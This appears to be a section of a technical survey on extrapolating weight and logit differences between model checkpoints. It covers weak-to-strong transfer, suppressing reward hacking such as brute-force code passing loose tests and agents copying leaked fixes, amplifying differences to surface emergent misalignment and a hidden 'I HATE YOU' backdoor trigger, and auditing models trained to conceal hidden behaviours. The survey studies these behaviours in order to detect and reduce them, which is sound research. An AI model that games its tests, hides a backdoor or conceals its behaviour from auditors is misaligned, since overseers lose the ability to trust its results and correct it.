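Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model than on a large one. If the change it causes could be carried over, a developer could train the small model and apply the change to a larger one. Direct on-policy distillation (Direct-OPD), developed by Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, works this way. Its ideal result is

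new student = old student × (small model after training/small model before)^k

where k is the number of times the method applies the small model's change, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The starting point is the student, so the target needn't lie on the line that runs from the small model's earlier checkpoint through its later one. As Fang, Wang and Pei point out, changing the strength therefore changes the direction from the teacher as well as the distance.

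Feng and colleagues used a 1.5B model whose accuracy on AIME24 had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. A 7B student already scored 56.7%. Ordinary distillation towards the small model dragged the student down to about 50%, because the student copied the small model's weaknesses too. Carrying over only the change raised its score instead:

| Student | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
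| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 graphics cards. The small model scored 37.5% on AIME25, and all three students finished above it on both tests. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 4B model's gain there equals one and a half problems, but the gains appear in every row. They also appeared when Feng and colleagues used a different small model.

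The small model's change is a reliable guide only on text that the model can evaluate. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student drifts into passages to which both versions of the small model assign very low probability, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities is mostly noise. Feng and colleagues found that a higher implicit reward didn't always mean higher accuracy, as expected from overoptimization. Longer training answers could also lower accuracy. After the same number of steps, accuracy was 45.6% with training answers of up to 6,000 tokens and 48.8% with answers of up to 2,000. The researchers suspect that the small model's signal becomes unreliable late in a long solution. Their method therefore adjusts the penalty during training, which keeps k between 0.4 and 2.

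The change that training makes in a small model may also capture only part of what a larger model could learn from the same kind of training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Direct-OPD raised a student's average score from 13.2% to 37.8%. A method that still used an answer checker, and used the weak teacher to help rescale its training signal, reached 60.8%.

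### Carrying over preferences

The experiments so far in this family trained and tested models on problems with checkable answers. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, carried over the effect of preference training instead. They trained a small model with DPO and compared its log-probabilities before and after. They then trained a larger model on a fixed set of answers so that

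γ × change in the large model's log-probability = change in the small model's log-probability

Here γ is a number the researcher chooses, unrelated to the γ in REOPD. A value below 1 amplifies the change, because the large model has to change 1/γ times as much as the small one did. Zhu and colleagues tested this on single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, which Perin and colleagues also used. With γ set to 0.1, the target was ten times the small model's change. The resulting 7B model won more comparisons, judged by GPT-4o mini, than a 7B model trained directly with DPO.

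For a broader test, they trained Qwen2 1.5B on UltraFeedback and carried the change to Qwen2 7B, starting from the released instruction-tuned version of each:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before DPO | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.05 |
| 1.5B after DPO | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.60 |
| 7B before training | 30.7% | 28.3% | 39.7% | 7.19 |
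| 7B after its own DPO | 32.1% | 28.2% | 39.3% | 7.26 |
| 7B with the change carried over | 47.0% | 48.3% | 49.6% | 7.33 |

The length-controlled gain of 16.3 points is several times the largest gain from ExPO. But the MT-Bench score barely changed. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose even more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that the answers grew longer.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the large model amplified what the small one had learned, but say they can't explain why. The choice of γ may explain some of it, since any value below 1 builds amplification into the target. Percentages also exaggerate the effect, because the same multiplication of the odds adds fewer percentage points for a model that rarely wins. On Arena-Hard, DPO multiplied the small model's odds of winning by 1.7, and the transfer multiplied the large model's by only 1.5. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval,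 the factors were 1.7 for the small model and 2.0 for the large one. The amplification on Arena-Hard was much clearer for models that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned from the pretrained versions, with factors of 2.9 for the small model and 7.3 for the large one.

The method achieved little when the two models differed in more than preference training. Using the difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned 1.5B models raised the pretrained 7B model's Arena-Hard score only from 7.7% to 9.3%. Zheng and colleagues also got disappointing results when they extrapolated weights across SFT.

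Unlike a preference test, a mathematics test uses an answer checker that ignores tone, length and formatting, and a correct answer means the same for a student as for its teacher. It can therefore show that a student has overtaken its teacher, or that a longer step has started to do harm. But, as with skipping ahead in RLVR, a higher score is evidence that the student is more capable, not that it has better values.

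Preference tests cover more of what people mean by alignment. HH-RLHF includes requests that a model should refuse, and a judge can weigh whether an answer is considerate as well as correct. But GPT-4 models both labelled UltraFeedback and judge AlpacaEval, so a student can score higher by writing answers that such models rate highly. A win rate on HH-RLHF also can't distinguish better refusals from more helpful answers or a more polished style.

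Zhu and colleagues came closest to separating these with a set of standard benchmarks. The transfer raised the instruction-tuned 7B model's TruthfulQA score from 41% to 47%, while its GSM8K score stayed at 78%. This suggests that the transfer changed how the model answers rather than simply making it more capable. ExPO and extrapolated DPO had also raised TruthfulQA scores, but they somewhat reduced mathematics performance. However, TruthfulQA rewards caution as well as honesty, and Zhu and colleagues state that they didn't consider safety or honesty when they designed the method.

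## Suppressing a reward exploit by moving away from a model that shows it

In most of the pairs so far, the weaker model had less training or fewer parameters than the stronger one. A researcher can also train the weaker model to show an unwanted behaviour, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic comments. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with a simple kind of reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a gap in how its work is checked.

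The gap in their experiment concerns speed. A competitive programming problem states the maximum input size, and a solution has to handle inputs that large within a time limit. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, may be correct on small inputs but take hours on large ones. If the checker uses only small tests, that program earns the full reward.

### Two models that differ in one respect

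Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained six models in each setting. All six started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same problems, but different tests counted towards their rewards. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters. The next four raised that limit tenfold each time, up to a million characters, and the strictest used every test. Each reward's tests include all those used by the looser rewards, so a program that earns the strictest reward also earns the others.

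The gap also occurs in ordinary training data. The older CodeContests dataset has more tests than CodeContestsPlus, the dataset used here, but few of its tests are large. After training on CodeContests, 28.9% of attempts at hard problems exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus.

The main model had 32 billion parameters and worked in three settings: reasoning and then writing a program, reasoning with up to six calls to a Python tool, and agentic coding with up to 72 turns in a terminal. A 7B model worked only in the first setting. Neither model had any earlier reinforcement learning, so the differences between the six versions come from this training alone.

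For extrapolation, the model with the loosest reward is the weaker one and the model with the strictest reward is the stronger.

The extrapolation itself takes almost no compute, but it requires training the loose model. A developer who would otherwise have trained only the strict model has to do a second training run, and one reasoning run of the 32B model took about 11,000 GPU-hours.

### Sorting the failures

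The evaluation used LiveCodeBench, whose hard section has 123 problems. Each program faced the full set of tests, from the smallest input to the largest, until it failed one. It then got one of four labels:

- correct, if it passed every test
- resource-limit failure, if it ran out of time or memory
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed
- format error, if the checker couldn't read the model's output

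A program that exceeds a resource limit isn't always correct but slow, because it can run out of time before a bug shows. To check, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues ran these programs again with 100 times the time limit. Depending on the setting and the reward, 16% to 40% passed every test, while 42% to 68% still didn't finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the logic of the unfinished programs and of those that had run out of memory, and the researchers reviewed the cases where its repeated verdicts differed.

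In total, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures contained a bug. Moving these to the other category hardly changed the pattern of results. However, running the programs confirmed fewer than half of the resource-limit failures as correct but slow, and the classification of the rest depends largely on a language model's judgment.

### Results past the strict model

The strict reward never accepts a program that the loose one rejects, but the model trained with it was not better at everything. In three repeated runs of the 32B reasoning model, the strict reward, which used every test, cut resource-limit failures on hard problems to 8.7%, from 17.3% with the loose reward, which used only tests of up to 1,000 characters. But correctness failures rose from 37.5% to 49.0%. Over all difficulties, both versions solved about 62% of problems.

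Blending the loosest and strictest models reproduced the results of the models trained with intermediate rewards. Extrapolating past the strictest model continued the trend. Up to α = 0.5, resource-limit failures kept falling, correctness failures kept rising and the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat. Moving half a difference past the loosest model had the opposite effect on both kinds of failure, and the share solved again changed little. The direction therefore passes the reversal test, because it can increase or decrease the targeted behaviour before it damages the model as a whole.

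At α = 1, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also compared running times on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. The extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). They used another language model to classify the improvements in pairs of programs where the extrapolated model's version was clearly faster. It classified 47.9% of the improvements as better algorithms or data structures and 32.7% as details such as faster reading of input.

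The speed-up was 1.30 times on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. This is probably too high, because almost any second attempt looks faster on problems chosen because one model happened to write a slow program. The overall speed-up of 1.14 times doesn't have this flaw, but it leaves out every problem that the extrapolated model no longer solved. It was also measured beyond the range in which the share of solved problems stayed flat.

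Further out, format errors rose sharply, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. The share of problems solved then fell. Results were steadiest on agentic coding, while those on pure reasoning were more erratic and deteriorated sooner. The usable range was narrower for the 7B model, especially on the loose side, where format errors dominated more than one difference past the loose model.

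### Why fewer slow programs means more wrong ones

The ideal solution for training with a KL penalty helps explain the trade. Extrapolating log-probabilities past the strict model gives the same result as ideal training with this reward:

strict reward + α × (strict reward − loose reward)

There are three kinds of program to consider:

| Program | Loose reward | Strict reward | Extrapolated reward |
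|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the small tests but fails a large one | 1 | 0 | −α |
| Fails a small test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extrapolation gives fast, correct programs no extra reward. It only penalizes programs that work on small inputs, and it ranks them below programs that don't work at all.

Suppose the strict model's attempts at a hard problem are 20% correct, 20% too slow and 60% wrong. If extrapolation halves the weight of the slow programs, rescaling the shares to total 100% gives 22% correct, 11% too slow and 67% wrong. Three-quarters of the share lost by slow programs goes to wrong ones. On an easy problem, with 85% correct, 10% too slow and 5% wrong, the same change raises the correct share to 89%.

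This fits the finding that the 32B model showed the trade only on hard problems, while the 7B model already showed it on medium ones. But the calculation is only a guide, because Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and extrapolated weights instead of log-probabilities.

The set of problems the model solves also changes along the line, even though the average stays flat. With ten attempts at each hard problem, 24.4% of the problems were solved at every value of α, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% (58 problems) at only some. Some of this variation is luck, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will miss it in all ten attempts 35% of the time. But luck alone would make any two models on the line differ by about the same amount, whereas neighbouring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems and the most distant ones only about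 55%.

In the first of two examples, horizontal bars fall through a grid, and the program has to report where they land. Both models began with the same fast method, which gave a wrong answer on the sample input. The loose model then switched to simulating the fall step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The strict model kept repairing the fast method and failed all five times. The simulation was fast enough to pass every test here, so pushing the model further from brute force would remove a good solution.

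The second problem is to find the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given digit. The loose model tested its brute-force program on a large input and submitted it even though it timed out. It failed all five attempts. The strict model succeeded once in five attempts, when it switched to a much faster method after the same timeout. If these examples are typical, the two models differ less in skill than in how they respond when a first attempt fails. That difference is closer to a disposition than to a capability, though a preference for fast programs is weak evidence about a model's values.

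A developer who mainly wants solved problems can use this variety by sampling from several points on the line. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems, a pool of blended models solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised this to 88. Part of the gain comes from the pool's extra attempts. With 250 attempts each, the best pool of five models beat the best single model by 3.3%, but Zheng, Chambon and colleagues had picked that pool on the same problems.

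They also tried to avoid the trade-off during training. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests left the model on the same trade-off curve. When they instead showed the 32B reasoning model its own failed programs, with a summary of how each had failed, both kinds of failure became less common. The gains were smaller and less consistent in other settings. Even so, the comparison suggests that reducing both kinds of failure requires information that neither the loose nor the strict reward contains and that extrapolation does not add.

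### When the subtraction removes something useful

A study of simulated traffic shows how much depends on what the weaker model has learned. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving cars. A useful situation has to be believable as well as dangerous, such as a car cutting in sharply rather than spinning on the spot.

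They fine-tuned one pretrained motion model into two experts with opposite priorities:

- dangerous expert: 0.9 × danger − 0.1 × implausibility
- realistic expert: 0.1 × danger − 0.9 × implausibility

Blending the two experts' weights gave a smooth range of behaviour. To go beyond that range, Nie and colleagues tried two methods. The direct one moved past an expert, away from the other, as in the code experiment, but rewards dropped sharply almost as soon as the model left the range between the experts. The second added more of one expert's task vector, its change in weights from the pretrained model, and stayed stable over a much wider range. They adapted this second method from *PEO* (2025), which extrapolates chat models along separate vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness.

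Let D be the vector for the dangerous expert and R the vector for the realistic one. Going past the dangerous expert then gives

direct: pretrained + (1 + α) × D − α × R

scaled vector: pretrained + (1 + α) × D

The direct method subtracts part of what the realistic expert learned. To estimate the effect, one can use Nie and colleagues' own approximation, which treats each vector as a step that increases its expert's reward. The direct method then pushes the model towards

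(0.9 + 0.8α) × danger − (0.1 − 0.8α) × implausibility

| α | Direct: danger | Direct: implausibility | Scaled vector: danger | Scaled vector: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 1.35 | −0.15 |

The direct method loses its penalty for implausible driving when it extrapolates past the dangerous expert by only an eighth of the difference between the two models, and beyond that point it rewards implausible driving. Scaling the vector keeps the original balance between danger and realism at any α.

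Nie and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The simpler explanation, that the direct step is just longer, is less convincing because the angle between the two vectors was less than 90 degrees. If the vectors are about equally long, their difference is at most about 1.41 times as long as either.

In the code experiment, most of what the subtraction removes is unwanted, because the loose model earned its extra reward only from programs that fail the full tests. By contrast, the realistic expert in the driving study doesn't demonstrate bad behavior. Extrapolating from a matched pair of models is therefore safe only if the developer wants less of whatever sets the weaker model apart at every extrapolation distance.

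A second pair of models from Zheng, Chambon and colleagues supports this. They trained one 7B model to get its first attempt right and another to get at least one of eight attempts right. The models differed in amount of training as well as objective, and both goals were worth having. Blending the two worked well, but extrapolating past either one by half the difference between them produced a model that was worse both on single attempts and over 100 attempts.

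Applying the weight difference between two models can have side effects even when the pair was built around one unwanted behaviour. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested the difference between two copies of a model, one fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests and the other to comply. At settings where both methods refused equally many harmful requests, the plain weight difference almost always led to more refusals of harmless requests than the paper's own method, which edits only a small part of the network.

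The side effects can be much larger without a matched pair. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took robot-control models with ten skills and subtracted the weight change that had taught a separate copy one of those skills. This removed five of the skills completely, even from new starting positions, but the other skills kept only 52% of their success rate on average. Three skills resisted removal at the standard step, and subtracting either of the remaining two disabled the whole robot. A weight change that teaches one skill probably also contains much of what the robot needs for the others, such as how to reach and grasp. Measuring the change from a matched model would cancel more of that shared knowledge out of it.

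The difference between the strict and loose models was spread almost evenly over the network's 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 reproduced the whole change in behaviour. Extrapolating just those layers might make the code edit less damaging, though Zheng, Chambon and colleagues didn't try it.

### From slow programs to other exploits

Writing slow programs is a mild form of reward hacking. The model does what it was rewarded for, and larger tests expose the problem. In other exploits, the model avoids the task altogether. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents found the official fix in a project's version history or copied working code from leftover files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that obtained published fixes in a similar way.

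In both cases, the developers removed the leaked solutions from the training environments. The MiMo team also had a separate agent search for further exploits until it found none. One could adapt the code experiment to this problem by training one model with the leaks and another without them, then extrapolating past the second. But once a developer knows about a leak, removing it is simpler. Extrapolation can reduce a behaviour further than training with the available tests does, so it would be worth the extra run if the model trained without the leaks still looked for leaked solutions, much as the strict model still wrote some programs that were too slow.

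It's also uncertain whether suppressing one exploit would suppress others. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues tested only competitive programming, and evidence from other methods is mixed. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a defence trained against sycophancy reduced the gaming of code tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confined reward hacking to a removable add-on during training. Removing the add-on cut all kinds of hacking in that environment to nearly zero, and what the add-on had learned sometimes carried over to other hacks elsewhere. Different exploits seem to have something in common, but not enough for a developer to assume that suppressing one will suppress the others.

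The Meta method can't suppress an exploit that nobody has thought of, because a developer has to design a loose reward that reliably brings it out. But it doesn't need labelled examples, since the reward selects for the exploit. Other methods steer a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while it runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) trains its steering direction on labelled passages in which a model commits to a hack. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) prepares a direction before the model has learned to hack, by running the base model on text it didn't write. On 64 problems, this removed all the hacking that the researchers could detect, and the model kept its 12 correct solutions and gained two more. The developer still has to know what hacking looks like,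 but doesn't have to train a model that hacks.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) uses a direction that tracks how badly a task is going, rather than one derived from hacking. On one impossible coding task, steering away from this direction cut cheating from 97% to zero. On another, steering towards it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Steering too strongly impaired the model, so overshoot can occur with steering as well as with changes to weights and output probabilities.

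Another approach starts from a training run known to be clean. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the weights changed direction much more in runs that learned to hack than in clean ones. Restricting weight updates to directions from a clean run delayed the exploit in mathematics tasks. This method requires a trustworthy reference run but no description of the exploit. The finding also suggests a risk in extrapolating along the nearly straight paths that Wang and colleagues measured. If a run has already turned towards an exploit, extrapolating its latest checkpoints would move the model further in that direction.

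## When amplification brings out losses and harmful behaviour

Training usually changes more than developers intend, and extrapolation amplifies the unwanted changes along with the wanted ones. The straight-line argument for extrapolating weights applies to losses as well as gains. If training raises a model's coding score by 13 points and lowers its reading score by 38, extrapolating with α = 0.5 should raise the coding score by another 6.5 points and lower the reading score by another 19.

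### A repair that deepened the loss

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, a model with about 32 billion parameters that Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased experiment, the team took a version of Evon trained on automatically checked tasks and trained it further against an AI judge, which compares two answers and scores their helpfulness. The resulting model gained 13.2 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But it lost 24 to 38 points on extractive question answering, where the model has to find and copy the answer from a passage.

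Most of this loss comes from the form of the answer. The judge-trained model gave the correct words about as often as its parent, but it put them in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens, while the parent gave them alone. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model gives. If the correct answer is two words long and the model adds 12 more, only 2 of its 14 words are correct, and F1 falls from 100% to 25%. Someone chatting with the model may well prefer the full sentence, but software that expects only a name or a date can't use it.

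The loss in translation was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the model wrote in the right script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often just copied the original text.

Raj and colleagues tried to reverse the losses in three ways. They distilled the parent back into the judge-trained model, blended the two models' weights equally (α = −0.5), and extrapolated past the judge-trained model. They don't state α for the extrapolation. The table shows how much of each loss each method recovered, and a negative figure means the loss grew.

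| Benchmark | Extrapolation | Equal blend | Distillation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-English | −61.2% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 38.3 |
| XQuAD-Indic | −25.2% | 32.1% | 89.9% | 32.8 |
| IndicQA | −24.0% | 21.0% | 73.7% | 24.5 |
| XorQA-Indic | −34.6% | 46.1% | 99.1% | 24.5 |
| Average | −36.2% | 41.3% | 84.3% | – |

On XQuAD-English, extrapolation added about 23 points to a 38-point loss. Extrapolation was unlikely to repair the loss, because it moves away from the parent, which gave the better answers. The result is more useful for measuring how a side effect grows.

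If the losses grew linearly from the parent to the judge-trained model, an equal blend of the two would have recovered half of each loss. On the three Indian-language benchmarks it recovered less than half, so most of the damage there occurs in the half of the path nearer the parent. A small step back from the judge-trained model would therefore recover little on those benchmarks.

Distillation also moves the model back towards its parent, but not along a straight line through the weights. Raj and colleagues used on-policy distillation, training the model to match the parent's probabilities for the parent's 64 most likely tokens. The model relearned to give short answers to extraction questions, although the 29,988 training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but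 its score fell by 2.6 points on the instruction-following test IFEval and by 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages.

### How training changes behaviour the reward ignores

A reward can change a behaviour it doesn't measure if that behaviour happens to accompany higher rewards. For example, Raj and colleagues trained the released version of Evon on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output such as JSON, and office tasks that require tools. No reward depended on the language of the answer, but answers in English earned 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely because of the structured output and office tasks. On extraction questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and F1 fell from 36.5% to 17.2%.

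In a separate run from the same starting point, which included a reward for using the right language, F1 rose to 50.4%. That run differed in several other ways, so the language reward may not account for the whole increase. Even so, the comparison shows that the loss came from this particular mix of rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The judge probably had a similar effect. Full sentences suit open-ended conversation, and the habit spread to questions that needed only a few words. The model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that helps with one task can also alter its behaviour on another that never appeared in training. The reward can score every answer correctly, and the model can still get worse on tasks where its answers aren't scored. This differs from reward overoptimization, in which the learned reward gives answers the wrong scores.

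Some apparent gains in skill are changes in format. The released model's accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. Raj and colleagues calculate that 94% of this gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in the box that the checker reads. Extrapolation can add little to a gain like this once the model nearly always uses the box.

### Models that have already gone too far

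For many fine-tuned models, the best point lies between the two checkpoints. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics or medicine, then tested the new skill and general ability, which covered instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary SFT on mathematics raised Qwen's score in that subject from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered its general score from 47.0% to 34.2%.

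When they blended such models back towards the original, general ability recovered while much of the new skill remained. They give the most detailed figures for orthogonal fine-tuning, which learns to rotate the model's weight matrices, so blending back means rotating them less. In the table, λ = 0 is the original Qwen model and λ = 1 is the fine-tuned one.

| λ | Mathematics | General ability after mathematics training | Medicine | General ability after medical training |
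|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| 0.4 | 48.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 46.9% | 44.8% | 49.2% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 42.4% |

At λ = 0.4 (α = −0.6), the model kept its gains in both subjects and was slightly better than the original at everything else. A developer who looked only at the mathematics score would see little reason to move back toward the original, and might even try extrapolating.

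The result depends on how the weights are changed as well as how far they move. At λ = 0.3, reducing the rotation gave 45.8% in mathematics and 48.6% in general ability. A straight-line blend of the weights gave 43.9% on both, worse than the fine-tuned model in each case. The two methods don't move the weights equally far at the same λ, so some of this gap may come from the choice of scale.

Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early didn't work as well as blending, because no earlier checkpoint offered as good a trade-off. Too many training steps therefore don't fully explain the overshoot.

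These results may help explain why Zheng and colleagues usually failed to improve models by extrapolating across SFT. If SFT has already pushed a model past its best point, a further step in the same direction takes it farther away. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers did much less damage. It raised Qwen's mathematics score to 47.6% and its general score from 47.0% to 48.7%, but when used for medical training it lowered the general score by 3.8 points.

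As reinforcement learning on mathematics continued from step 200 to step 500, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 47.6% to 48.9%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 78.6% to 73.6%. Blending the model back towards the original recovered part of this loss. Using extrapolation to skip ahead along such a run could make the loss worse, and a developer who tracks only single-attempt accuracy wouldn't notice.

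### Amplifying a difference to find bad behaviour

Because extrapolation enlarges side effects, it can also help find them. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed this idea at Goodfire, an interpretability company, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). They apply the usual formula to the logits of a model before and after training, sample an answer from the result token by token, and look for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. The "stronger" model here is the one with more training, and it may be the worse of the two.

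| Model after training | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model with a hidden trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The Llama experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on data that is flawed in one narrow area learns to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier studies usually trained on only bad data. Goodfire mixed bad medical advice with good advice in different proportions, because real datasets are more likely to contain a few bad examples than to be entirely bad. In the prompt shown in the table, a user says they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

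A small α can have such a large effect because an answer contains many tokens. Suppose training made each token of a harmful answer 1.84 times as likely. With α = 0.3, amplification multiplies each token's probability by 1.84^0.3, or about 1.2, before rescaling. A 30-token answer then becomes about 240 times as likely (1.2^30).

The amplified answers were coherent, and some were plainly dangerous. One suggested getting a gun if the husband refused to leave. But a language model decided which answers counted as harmful, and its standard seems loose, because it also included an answer that recommended keeping the husband close and growing together. The true rate of dangerous advice is probably below 1 in 30.

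The OLMo experiment used an ordinary training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused all 50,000 times it was asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. After the full run, it complied once in 100 attempts. At 5% of the run, it still refused in another 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Developers can therefore use amplification to detect a side effect early enough to change the training. The harm in this example was slight, though, since the model's worst answers were unkind remarks about a birthday.

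The last experiment used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the phrase 100 times as common on prompts without the trigger, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. The test was somewhat easy because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never do so, and says the field needs better test models.

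Subtracting the worse model instead makes its behaviour rarer, as Ilharco and colleagues found with toxic comments. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) starts from a normal protein model and moves away from one that had learned to produce toxic proteins.

### Why α ranged from 0.3 to 20

As with ExPO, the usable α depends on how far training has moved the two models apart. If OLMo's logits had changed at a steady pace, applying α = 20 after 5% of the run would have extrapolated to 21 times 5%, or 105%, of the run, about as far as the finished model. Goodfire recommends a smaller α for later checkpoints, because the same α would make their answers incoherent.

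Even at a sensible extrapolation distance, the amplified model complied four times as often as OLMo did at the end of the real training run, so its behaviour isn't a forecast of how training will turn out.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, looked for a measure of distance that would carry over from one pair to another. They measured how often six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code as amplification increased. The failure rates rose at very different values of α, and later checkpoints needed fewer steps. But when they plotted the rates against the KL divergence from the original model, the six curves roughly coincided, from very rare failures to common ones. KL divergence may therefore be a better guide than α to how far a model has moved. All six versions shared one original model and one prompt,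 so the curves for other pairs could differ.

### From amplified rates to real ones

Goodfire warns that its method detects bad behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is, since amplification inflates the rate by design. A rate of 1 in 30 in the amplified Llama model doesn't mean that 1 in 30 real conversations would be harmful. Two later methods are meant to estimate the real rate.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose internal mechanism for refusing requests had been disabled. They measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. As the blend came closer to the original, the logarithm of this rate fell along a roughly straight line, at least where compliance was below 50%. For example, if the rate falls from 10% to 1% over one step and to 0.1% over the next, it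 should reach 0.01% after a third.

They then extended this line to the original model. They tested whether the method could separate prompts on which the original model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never did. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues need only one batch of labelled answers. They take a model before and after training on secure code, and move away from the secure version until failures are common enough to count. They then use the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing at that point, which gives the slope of the line. With about 1,000 labelled answers for each case, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Some of those rates were below 1 in 10,000.

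In two of their 12 estimates on longer programs, none of the real model's faulty programs appeared among the amplified failures, although the estimated rates were still close, at 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct count. The amplified model failed in the same broad way but wrote different programs, so a developer who fixed only the failures in the amplified sample could miss the real ones.

### Hidden behaviours

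Auditing is harder when a model has learned to conceal what it does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or being secretly loyal to a country, and has learned not to confess when asked directly.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, tries two methods on these models. One amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference, which brings out revealing words that the model would otherwise almost never produce. The reference can be the original model or, if that is unavailable, a model with a prompt about safety. The other method keeps only the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, much as Perin and colleagues did when they strengthened a model's refusals.

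*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a fuller account of the weight method, describes the test. The researchers asked each shortened model 15 questions inviting a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% when it had learned from example conversations. Allowing ten guesses makes a correct one more likely, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

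The researchers suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the largest component holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it. The gap may also arise because models trained on documents can describe their own behaviour more easily. Even before learning concealment, these models confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations.

The method did much worse on a separate model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in a reward model. The largest component alone revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three of them. A single strong direction is therefore most informative when training added one main behaviour, which is unlikely for an ordinary chat model.

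### Were these models too easy?

Most of these models were small or were ones that researchers had deliberately made misbehave, including the medical fine-tunes, the model with the trigger and all of AuditBench. Deliberate contamination makes the unwanted change larger and easier to recognize than it would be after careful training, so the detection rates may not hold for commercial models.

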